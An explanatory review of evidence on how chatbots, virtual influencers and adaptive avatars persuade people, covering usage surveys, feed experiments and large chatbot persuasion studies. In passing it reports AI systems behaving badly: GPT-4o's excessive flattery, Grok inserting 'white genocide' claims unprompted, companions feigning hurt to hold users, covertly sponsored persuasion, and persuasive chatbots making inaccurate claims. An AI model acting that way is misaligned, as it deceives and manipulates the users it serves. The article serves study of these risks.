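# Conversational AI, virtual influencers and adaptive avatars as persuaders: psychological risks and the state of the evidence

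## What conversational agents, virtual influencers and adaptive avatars are

Conversational agents are programs that answer people in dialogue, virtual influencers are invented people who post on social media, and adaptive avatars are digital faces, bodies or voices that change with the person they address. All three can deliver arguments, advice and advertising, and can attract the trust or affection that people usually reserve for one another. Psychologists, political scientists and marketing scholars want to know how much this lets them influence what people believe, feel and buy, and whether it harms users. So far, researchers have studied text chatbots far more rigorously than virtual influencers, and adaptive avatars least of all.

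### The three kinds of system

A conversational agent composes its own replies in dialogue. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Earlier programs relied on scripts. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, picked out keywords in what the user typed and returned a prepared phrase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Today's agents run on a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers then use human feedback to train the model to give the kinds of answer people prefer. They therefore control the system's general tendencies, and can add standing instructions, but they don't write the individual replies.

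An AI companion is a conversational agent that people design or use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Character.AI offers conversations with customisable characters, and Replika lets users choose what sort of relationship they have with it. "Companion" describes a purpose more than a technology, since people can use a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT for help with both a spreadsheet and a divorce. General-purpose chatbots also recall earlier conversations and keep up a friendly tone, and the Congressional Research Service notes that many of them do not avoid intimate subjects.

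A virtual influencer is an invented, computer-generated persona that posts and promotes on social media as a human creator would. The most famous is Miquela, or Lil Miquela, whose Instagram account opened in April 2016 with no explanation of what she was. Two years later, her makers staged a fake "hack" to reveal that she came from Brud, a Los Angeles start-up. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) describes how such a persona is made now. An agency, a brand or a single operator writes a character brief with a name, age, city and backstory. Image and video models, adapted on a set of reference pictures, keep the face the same across hundreds of posts, whereas early personas needed a 3D artist for each post. A sponsor then briefs the operator and pays a fee, much as it would with a human influencer. Some virtual influencers don't look human. *Virtual influencers*, by Audrezet, Koles and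 colleagues, mentions Guggimon, a rabbit with 1.3 million Instagram followers.

An adaptive avatar is a digital face, body or voice that changes in response to the person it addresses. Among widely used products, companion apps come closest to this. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a think-tank study of young people in the UK, lists human-like avatars, customisable personalities and long-term memory among the common features of apps such as Replika and Nomi. These avatars are adaptive in a loose sense, because users choose a face and then hear it say things fitted to their own history. A more fully adaptive avatar detects the user's expression and responds with its own. Both are called avatars, but results for one do not necessarily apply to the other.

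| | Conversational agent | Virtual influencer | Adaptive avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ChatGPT | Miquela | The on-screen figure in a companion app such as Replika |
| Who controls the message | The developer sets tendencies and rules; software composes each reply | A studio, agency or brand writes or approves the posts | Whoever supplies the words, often a developer through a language model |
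| Does it reply? | Yes, at every turn | Sometimes, through staff or software | Yes, when a conversational agent drives it |
| Does it adapt to the individual? | Yes, to the conversation and often to earlier ones | Public posts do not; private replies can | Yes, in looks, manner or voice, to varying degrees |

These categories already overlap. Many current chatbots accept and produce speech and images as well as text, so developers can give a companion a face and a voice without building a new kind of system. Rijo reports that a language model may now draft a virtual influencer's captions and its replies to direct messages. Meta launched 28 AI characters in September 2023. Audrezet and colleagues' definition of virtual influencers, written for a special issue of a marketing journal, includes personas that an AI system manages and "real-time interaction" with the audience. An influencer of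 that sort is a conversational agent with a public following. However, most people who scroll past Miquela have seen only a picture and a caption, and an experiment with pictures and captions provides little evidence about what happens once the persona writes back.

### How many people use them

Surveys of companion use give answers anywhere from 4% to 80%. The groups surveyed differ, but much of the spread comes from the wording.

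The low figure is for American adults. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 of them in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center. About half (49%) used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them daily. One in ten had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, as had one in five of those under 30. Pew's chart of uses from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), puts companionship at 4%.

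Three months later, the Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". The category covered anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these was amusement, and two thirds of the group had used a model for that. Only 20% of the group had used AI for company when lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure, so the two surveys' findings on behaviour differ much less than their headlines suggest.

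British figures need the same care:

- DSIT, the UK government's science and technology department, found that 56% of adults had used AI that produces human-like text or speech in the previous three months.
- Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the communications regulator, reports that 54% of adults use AI tools and that 12% of those users do so for conversation. That is between 6% and 7% of all adults.
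- The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a much higher number, 33% of 2,028 people, for any emotional use in the past year. Weekly use was 8% and daily use 4%.
- Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 31% of people who use these models at least weekly sought personal or emotional support from them. The base here is regular users, so nobody should read it as a third of the country.

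A "small but notable minority" of UK adults use dedicated companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026). Autonomy found that 80% of Britons aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, and that about half of those were regular users. It also puts the number of monthly users of English-language companion apps at 68 million worldwide. Estimates for American teenagers vary widely. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group quoted by Broadband Breakfast (2026), says more than 70% use chatbots for companionship, while Pew found that just under 12% use them for emotional support or advice, as reported in Patton's *Science on the Hill highlights growing use of AI chatbots by teens* (2026). The lower figures are probably a better starting point for estimating how many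 people rely on AI for comfort, since the higher ones are best treated as counts of people who have ever tried it.

There is no comparable figure for virtual influencers. Audrezet and colleagues counted more than 7.6 million followers for Miquela across six platforms in April 2025, but this total counts a person once for each account they follow. Following is also a weak sign of attention. Digiday found that Miquela's Instagram account, with nearly 2.5 million followers, was losing almost 15,000 a month. An often-repeated statistic is that 58% of Americans follow at least one virtual influencer. It appears to come from *Virtual Influencers Survey + INFOGRAPHIC*, an online marketing survey of about 1,044 adults in March 2022, and has since been repeated in an interview on Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's site. It deserves little weight, because it would mean that following a virtual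 influencer was more common in 2022 than using a chatbot was in 2026. Official statisticians do not seem to have asked the question.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Writers on AI do not agree on what to call the influence these systems have. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works by threats or irresistible incentives, exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances, and persuasion is influence a person can at least in theory resist. They divide persuasion further into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's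 decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but a system can also manipulate without stating anything untrue, by exploiting guilt or fear.

Other scholars use "persuasion" only for rational influence, and this narrower meaning is easier to use consistently. They define persuasion as changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication that the person can inspect and reject, and manipulation as influencing people by deceiving them, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement.

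Real conversations mix rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Both kinds of influence can have good or bad outcomes. Excellent reasons may persuade someone to cook a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to. The objection to manipulation is that it wrongs people by failing to respect their ability to decide for themselves, even when the result suits them.

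An attitude score can therefore show that people's attitudes changed, but not why. If people rate a policy more highly after talking to a chatbot, the score is the same whether good evidence or a fabricated statistic persuaded them. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check the claims in the transcripts or deliberately vary the chatbot's tactics.

### Four ideas from psychology

Most of the research leans on a few older theories, all of them from before large language models.

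In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University argued that people treat computers as social actors. Their participants knew they were using machines but were still polite to them, rating a computer's performance more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. If this habit is automatic, telling users that they are talking to software may not stop it.

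A parasocial relationship is a bond that a person feels with a media figure who does not know them or cannot return the feeling. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to describe audiences who felt they knew a broadcaster. It applies readily to influencers, human or virtual. It fits chatbots less well because they reply, use the person's name and may refer to earlier conversations, so the exchange is two-way even if only the person feels affection.

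Source credibility is the degree to which an audience takes a speaker to be expert and trustworthy. Carl Hovland's group at Yale showed in the 1950s that the same message tends to persuade people more when they find its source credible. Chatbots start with a fair amount of credibility. In the survey by Enock and Margetts, between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI-generated information at least somewhat on subjects such as health, elections and the law, but only 38% did on personal relationships. Experts still ranked higher on most topics. A virtual influencer's credibility is less straightforward, because it cannot have tried the products it recommends.

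Persuasion knowledge is people's awareness that someone is trying to sell to them or win them over. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994 that people learn over a lifetime how advertisers and salespeople work, and use that knowledge when they notice an attempt to persuade them. Noticing an attempt often makes them more guarded. They may not notice a recommendation halfway through a chat about insomnia, because it may lack any cue like the sponsor's tag on a product photo.

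### How to read the results

These theories say what might happen, and experiments test whether it does. An invented example covers most of the vocabulary.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a new tram line. They recruit 1,000 people, all of whom start at an average of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then draws lots. It sends 500 people to a treatment group, whose chatbot argues for the tram, and 500 to a control group, whose chatbot talks about gardening. This is random assignment, and it makes the groups alike, apart from chance, in age, politics and everything else that nobody thought to measure. Afterwards the treatment group averages 58 and the control group 52. Looking only at the first group, one would credit the chatbot with 8 points. But the gardeners rose by 2 without hearing a word about trams, perhaps because the tram was in the news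 that week, so the effect is 58 − 52 = 6 percentage points. (Strictly, a percentage point is a difference between two percentages. Persuasion researchers use the term for one point on any scale from 0 to 100.)

The result depends on the control group. If the other 500 people had read a leaflet in favour of the tram, the experiment would have measured how much more persuasive a conversation is than a leaflet, and the effect would probably have been smaller.

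Not every study uses a scale from 0 to 100, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread. If the answers roughly form a bell curve, about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation here is 24 points, the 6-point effect is 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25 standard deviations. A shift of 0.4 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.6 is also 0.25 standard deviations. With groups of this size, chance alone could put the 6-point estimate off by about 3 points in either direction, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 9 points.

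People also drop out or ignore instructions, especially in trials that last for weeks. Suppose that 100 of the 500 people in the treatment group never opened the chat and averaged 42, while the 400 who opened it averaged 62. The intent-to-treat effect compares everyone as assigned, whether or not they took part, and is again 6 points. Comparing only those 400 with the control group would give 10 points, but people who open a chat about trams probably liked trams more to begin with, and the control group also includes people who would not have opened it. If the chat had no effect on those who never opened it, the 6-point average came entirely from the four fifths who did, and the effect on them was 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 points. The 6 points estimate the average effect when a company or campaign offers the chat to people like these, and the 7.5 points estimate the effect on those who open it.

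Preregistration addresses selective reporting. A team that measured twenty unrelated attitudes would expect about one to pass the usual test of statistical significance even if its chatbot had no effect, and could then write a paper about only that one. Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypothesis, main outcome and planned analysis before collecting data, so readers can compare the paper with the plan. A preregistered study can still be too small or test a poorly chosen question.

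## How they differ from recommender systems

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks existing items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Facebook, TikTok and X use recommenders to fill their feeds, and online shops use them to arrange their pages. Critics blamed recommenders for political hostility well before chatbots could sustain an argument. Researchers have therefore had time to run large experiments on feeds, and the results give a baseline for judging newer systems.

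Text chatbots differ most clearly from recommender systems. A virtual influencer is another account whose posts a recommender ranks, rather than an alternative to the recommender. A chatbot usually writes what an adaptive avatar says, so what is true of chatbot arguments is probably true of the avatar's too, though what its face and voice add is unknown.

### One purchase, two kinds of influence

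A woman who travels seven kilometres to work by bus might be half thinking of buying an electric bike but worry about theft.

A social feed's recommender system starts by collecting candidate posts. X published its code in January 2026. Its system pools posts from the accounts a user follows with posts from the rest of the platform, and ranks them all by the predicted probability of engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Engagement can be a click, a like, a reply or time spent watching. A common way to score a post is to multiply the predicted probability of each kind of engagement by a weight and add up the results.

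Suppose a recommender system ranks posts for a woman's feed, counting a click as 1 and a comment as 10. A video about a stranger's electric bike has a 10% chance of getting a click from her and a 4% chance of getting a comment, so it scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 0.50. A friend's holiday photo has a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.30 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.40. The system ranks the bike video first, although she is three times as likely to click on the photo.

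She watches the video to the end. The system records this, raises its estimate of how likely she is to watch similar videos, and the next day shows her a review and a manufacturer's advertisement. After two weeks she has seen forty posts about electric bikes, and the bikes have come to seem normal. But nobody has dealt with her worry about theft. The system cannot write an answer for her, though she may get one if someone has posted a video about locks and the system predicts that she will watch it.

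Companies also rank content to lengthen sessions and bring people back, because they can sell users' attention to advertisers, as an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains. People may not want the content that holds their attention. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them.

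Now suppose she asks a chatbot whether an electric bike is worth the money. It asks about her route and budget, and she mentions that her bus pass costs £80 a month and that her knee hurts on hills. It composes an argument tailored to her: a £1,600 bike would cost the same as 20 months of bus passes, and the motor would spare her knee. She objects that someone would steal it, so the chatbot suggests a folding model to keep under her desk. She says she couldn't carry one up the stairs, so it looks for a lighter one. Her objections show why she is hesitating, which clicks rarely do. If the chatbot stores details between sessions, she might ask about knee exercises a week later and get a reminder about the bike.

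All of this could be good advice. But if a manufacturer had paid for the chatbot to mention the folding model, and the chatbot had exaggerated the model's merits, it could also be manipulation, and she would have trouble telling the difference.

### A search page against a chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments similar to this example. In total, 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored title about 20% of the time.

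One group used a search page that moved sponsored titles towards the top, and 22.4% of the group chose a sponsored title. Another group used a chatbot that listed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally, and 26.8% chose one, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the same chatbot to persuade people to take the sponsored titles, 61.2% did. The large increase therefore came from the arguments the chatbot composed, since the chat window alone made little or no difference. The five language models in the study were about equally persuasive.

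Fewer than a quarter of the persuasion group reported noticing any bias, and the group mostly stood by its choices. When the researchers offered each person a dollar in place of the book, people the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. After learning which titles were sponsored, they became about 5 percentage points less likely to keep it, while the search group hardly changed.

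The stakes were also low. In every group, more than 60% of people took the dollar they were offered, so the chatbot was steering choices between books that most of them valued at less than a dollar. Expensive products, such as electric bikes, might be harder to sell this way. The search page promoted its titles by position alone, and persuasive descriptions might have narrowed the gap between it and the chatbot.

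A search page also differs from a social feed because people go to it with a request, as they do to a chatbot. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a feed or a chatbot promoting the same position and then compared their attitudes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites the nearest equivalent for emotional effects, an experiment that did not test persuasion but found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did.

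### Which differences have evidence behind them

Many claims about what makes chatbots different began as forecasts. Burtell and Woodside (2023) made several in *Artificial Influence*, just as chatbots were becoming popular, and some have held up better than others.

A chatbot writes new content, while a recommender selects from what already exists. The book experiment suggests that this difference matters for purchases. The difference is shrinking, though, because people now use language models to write many of the posts that recommenders rank.

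Chatbots also answer objections. It is harder to tell whether these answers are what change people's minds, because a conversation usually also provides more information than a post and holds attention for longer. An experiment would have to separate these factors to show that the answers themselves persuade.

Another observed difference is that a chatbot's reply goes privately to one person, whereas other people can usually see a post in a feed and can correct it underneath or show it to a journalist. False claims seem likely to last longer in private conversations, but this is a prediction. Salvi and colleagues add that outsiders would struggle to audit a commercial chatbot without its instructions and logs.

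A recommender has to infer from clicks that someone has a bad knee, but a chatbot's user may simply say so. Burtell and Woodside cite a study in which Replika users moved fairly quickly to sharing intimate details. When they wrote, the use of such details for persuasion was hypothetical. They imagined a virtual romantic partner that recommends a restaurant because the restaurant pays, or asks what the user thought of a political debate and then casts doubt on one of the candidates. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) suggests that a familiar chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could earn more trust than the unfamiliar ones used in most experiments.

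Low cost sets chatbots apart from human canvassers, but not from recommender systems, which were already cheap. Political campaigns spend heavily on advertising and need volunteers to knock on doors, and Burtell and Woodside expected AI to replace most of the people who do this work. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, so part of that forecast has come true. Composing a chatbot's reply generally takes more computing than ranking a post for a recommender. As Salvi and colleagues point out, the expense of running language models gives companies a reason to sell advertising inside conversations, and several have begun to try it.

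### AI companions and attachment

The remaining claim is that people form relationships with chatbots that they could not form with a feed. De Freitas, a researcher at Harvard Business School, bases the fullest version of it on attachment theory. Psychologists developed the theory to explain the bond between infants and the adults who look after them, and later extended it to adults. It holds that people have an innate system, set off by stress, that makes them seek out someone reliable. An attachment has four signs:

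- The person tries to stay close to the other.
- Separation or loss causes distress.
- The person turns to the other for comfort.
- The relationship gives the person enough security to go off and do other things.

De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four, and that companions are "hyper attachment" objects, which provoke unusually strong attachment. De Freitas compares them with other things people become attached to. A celebrity seems to have an inner life but does not reply. A pet responds, is nearly always there and does not judge, but understands little of what its owner says. A friend understands and responds, but may be asleep or may disapprove. A companion app seems to have an inner life, understand its user and respond without judgement at any hour.

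A companion can also appear to need the user. People have a second system, for giving care, which responds to signs of distress in others. If a companion acts hurt when someone tries to leave, leaving means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning something that seems to be suffering. De Freitas notes that companion apps typically make money from engagement, which gives their developers an incentive to use this response. A feed can offer one more video, but it has no character who could plausibly seem upset when the user closes the app.

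The theory explains why people might become attached to AI companions in a way they don't to recommender feeds, but the word "hyper" overstates the evidence. De Freitas decided which features each kind of attachment figure has, and the comparison leaves out things a friend offers and an app does not, such as practical help or the fact that the friend could have chosen to be elsewhere. De Freitas also considers the evidence for the fourth sign of attachment, feeling secure enough to do other things, the most tentative.

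The account makes testable predictions. If it is right, increasing people's attachment to an AI companion should make its guilt-inducing farewells work better on them. Feelings of responsibility for the AI should also help explain why some users see less of other people, even after researchers control for how much comfort those users get from it.

An attached user may not believe what a companion says about tax or vaccines, just as many people love relatives whose political opinions they ignore. Whether attachment leads to belief needs its own evidence. The theory would group most virtual influencers with celebrities, because they rarely reply. If the caregiving argument is correct, an avatar that can look hurt should have a stronger emotional pull than text, but this too is a prediction.

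### Training on approval

Another worry is that developers train chatbots on human feedback that doesn't record why someone liked a reply, so the training reinforces whatever led to the approval.

Suppose the commuter badly wants a £4,000 bike that she can't afford. If 80% of people in her position would give a thumbs-up to encouragement, and 60% to an honest warning about the price, training on those ratings will favour encouragement, even if nobody intends the model to flatter. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said that the update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

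A chatbot that flatters users adjusts its replies to suit them. It would be more serious if training rewarded the chatbot for changing the users themselves, for example by making them more dependent on it or easier to please. This would be most likely if developers rewarded outcomes over weeks, such as whether people keep coming back, because gradual changes in users would then have time to increase the reward.

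People first had this worry about recommender systems. A recommender scores better when its users are predictable, so it might learn to show posts that make them more predictable, perhaps by making them more extreme. Burtell and Woodside cite a simulation in which a recommender shifted preferences in ways that would not have happened naturally, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. A chatbot would have more ways to shift preferences, since it can praise, console and argue, while a recommender can only choose the next item.

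The nearest real example is Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft created in China in 2014. Its developers optimised it for the number of conversational turns in a session, and their own study reported an average of 23, compared with nine for text conversations between people. This suggests that a company can successfully design a chatbot to prolong conversation, but it is not evidence that Xiaoice changed anyone's beliefs. Researchers have observed that training chatbots on approval leads to flattery, but the idea that chatbots will reshape users is still a prediction. Developers can limit the problem by giving less weight to users' ratings and more to trained raters or written rules.

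### What feeds do to people's attitudes

Most experiments on feeds have measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political party than towards the other one. Researchers suspected that the loop that filled the commuter's feed with bikes also worked with political posts. As Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, people engage with posts that match their views, the algorithm counts this as success, and they get more of the same.

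Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to test such ideas on consenting American users around the 2020 election. The changes were large and the effects on attitudes were hard to find:

- Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with one that put the newest posts first. Over three months people spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.
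- Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. They cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources to 36%, against 54% in the control group, and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.
- In a third experiment, which Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, summarises, researchers hid every reshared post. Users saw less political news, but polarisation did not change significantly.
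- Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid about a quarter of them to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest to do so for one week. The effects on polarisation were close to zero.
- *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* covers an experiment that removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks, among 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. It had no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates.

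Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but not smaller ones. Allcott and colleagues point out that removing a platform from everyone's life could have different effects from paying some individuals to leave it for a few weeks. Iyer notes that people with a newest-first feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked as usual.

The experiment by Guess and colleagues may also understate the effects of Facebook's usual ranked feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranking during the experiment to reduce misinformation about the election. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views in the ranked feed fell by about 24%, so the control group saw less news from these sources than it usually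 would.

Later experiments, run without the platforms' help, found small effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,256 X users browsed for ten days in the summer of 2024 with an extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days, the extension began to move such posts down for some people and add more of them for others. People rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges from nearly zero to more than 4 points. Three quarters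 of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a possible reason why the Meta experiments had detected so little. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Those who switched were, for instance, 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Among those who had been using the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one changed none of these opinions, and neither switch affected polarisation.

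The researchers' explanation is that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. They kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off. If so, an experiment that turns an algorithm off, as Guess and colleagues did, can miss influence the algorithm has already had. One experiment on one platform can't show how often this happens.

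The longest of these trials, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. The rankings favoured posts that might bridge political divisions, or added reliable news. Among 9,386 people, they reduced affective polarisation by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. On the tram scale in the earlier example, where the standard deviation was 24 points, that is about two thirds of a point. On the same scale, the shift in opinions on X would be about 3 points. The extension that changed the rankings worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feed on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone.

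### Who starts the conversation

These figures are not directly comparable with those from chatbot experiments, which can look much larger. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved views on universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, but the chatbot had instructions to change people's minds on a single policy that few of them had thought much about. The feed experiments mostly changed the order of posts that other people had written, and then measured feelings about political parties, which are probably harder to shift.

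A feed also reaches people who did not ask, and its ranking determines which subjects they see at all. Measuring the effect of a single conversation does not capture this advantage. A chatbot mostly responds to questions. The woman with the bad knee might see forty bike videos without ever having wondered about bikes, but the chatbot could try to persuade her only after she brought up the subject or something close to it. Total influence depends on the number of people reached as well as the effect on each. A ranking change that moves ten million people by half a point produces the same total shift as conversations that move half a million people by ten points.

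Velez and colleagues make this argument about politics, where few people raise any given issue with a chatbot. When their chatbot slipped arguments into ordinary conversations for eight weeks, views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, about as little as polarisation moved in the trial by Stray and colleagues. The argument is weaker for AI companions, whose regular users may talk to them every day about their own lives, and for shopping, where people ask for recommendations.

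A company could get around the limit by having its chatbot raise a subject unprompted, but users may notice. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed it themselves.

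## Experiments with a single persuasive conversation

Researchers who study AI persuasion usually pay people to discuss one subject with a text chatbot for about ten minutes, and they give the chatbot careful instructions for changing minds. These conditions favor persuasion more than those of the Grok case, where the claims about South Africa were clumsy and users had come to talk about something else. The experiments are among the best controlled in the field and have found some of its largest effects. They all test text chatbots, so they are not evidence about virtual influencers or avatars.

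### The standard design

Most of these experiments work like the tram example. A typical participant signs up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. They then exchange messages for a few minutes with a chatbot that argues for the statement or, in the control group, with one that discusses a neutral topic such as recycling. Afterwards they rate the statement again. The persuading chatbot argues for its assigned position whatever the participant thinks, so some people already agree with it.

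*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the biggest experiments of this kind, three British studies in which 76,977 participants (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812) discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they continued for seven, which took about nine minutes. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed.

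In the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points further, so the message alone produced most of the effect. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two American studies and found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British study probably deserves more weight because of its size, but it doesn't isolate how much the replies themselves add.

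### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues studied how a company or campaign could make a chatbot more persuasive. They varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the user.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Model size is often measured by the computing used in pre-training, when a model learns from text, and a tenfold increase in that computing was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Post-training, when developers shape how the model behaves, could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, though researchers believe the two are the same size. The team estimates that a hundredfold increase in pre-training computing would add only 3.2 points.

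The researchers then trained models specifically to persuade. Having them imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made almost no difference. A reward model, a second model that scores the first one's drafts, worked better. The team trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of freely downloadable models. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a very small model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Someone who wanted a persuasive chatbot would therefore not need a leading company's permission or its best model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter.

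The chatbot's persuasiveness also depended on its instructions. The team wrote eight sets, most of them based on theories of persuasion. Telling the chatbot to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques well regarded by political scientists did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks questions and listens without judging.

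### Personalised arguments

Many people expected personal data to be AI's main advantage as a persuader, and early results seemed to support them. In one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), participants rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. They were also willing to donate slightly more to a politician who used matching messages. But these participants mostly judged the messages, and people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their own opinion.

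Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much participants' opinions changed. They tried three ways of personalising: giving the chatbot the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it, training models on conversations labelled with such details, and training the reward model on them. The trained versions also used nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point in any of the studies. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for tailored messages.

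This is good evidence that a questionnaire's worth of personal data does little to make a chatbot's political arguments more persuasive. It's weaker evidence about adapting to people in general, because the experiments measured the value of having that data in advance, and chatbots without it could still read everything the participant typed. Nine facts and a short explanation are also much less than a companion app might hold after a year of nightly conversation, and nobody has run an equivalent experiment with that much history.

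### Facts and accuracy

The most effective instructions apparently worked by making chatbots give more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. When told to provide information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions in the three studies, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

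The team rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate overall, but accuracy fell in the most persuasive conditions. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, it was 62% under the information instructions and 78% under the others. The researchers also estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate.

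The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the team told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a chatbot told to produce many facts runs short of accurate ones. Whatever the cause, if almost a third of the evidence a person heard was false, some of the influence on them was closer to manipulation than to persuasion.

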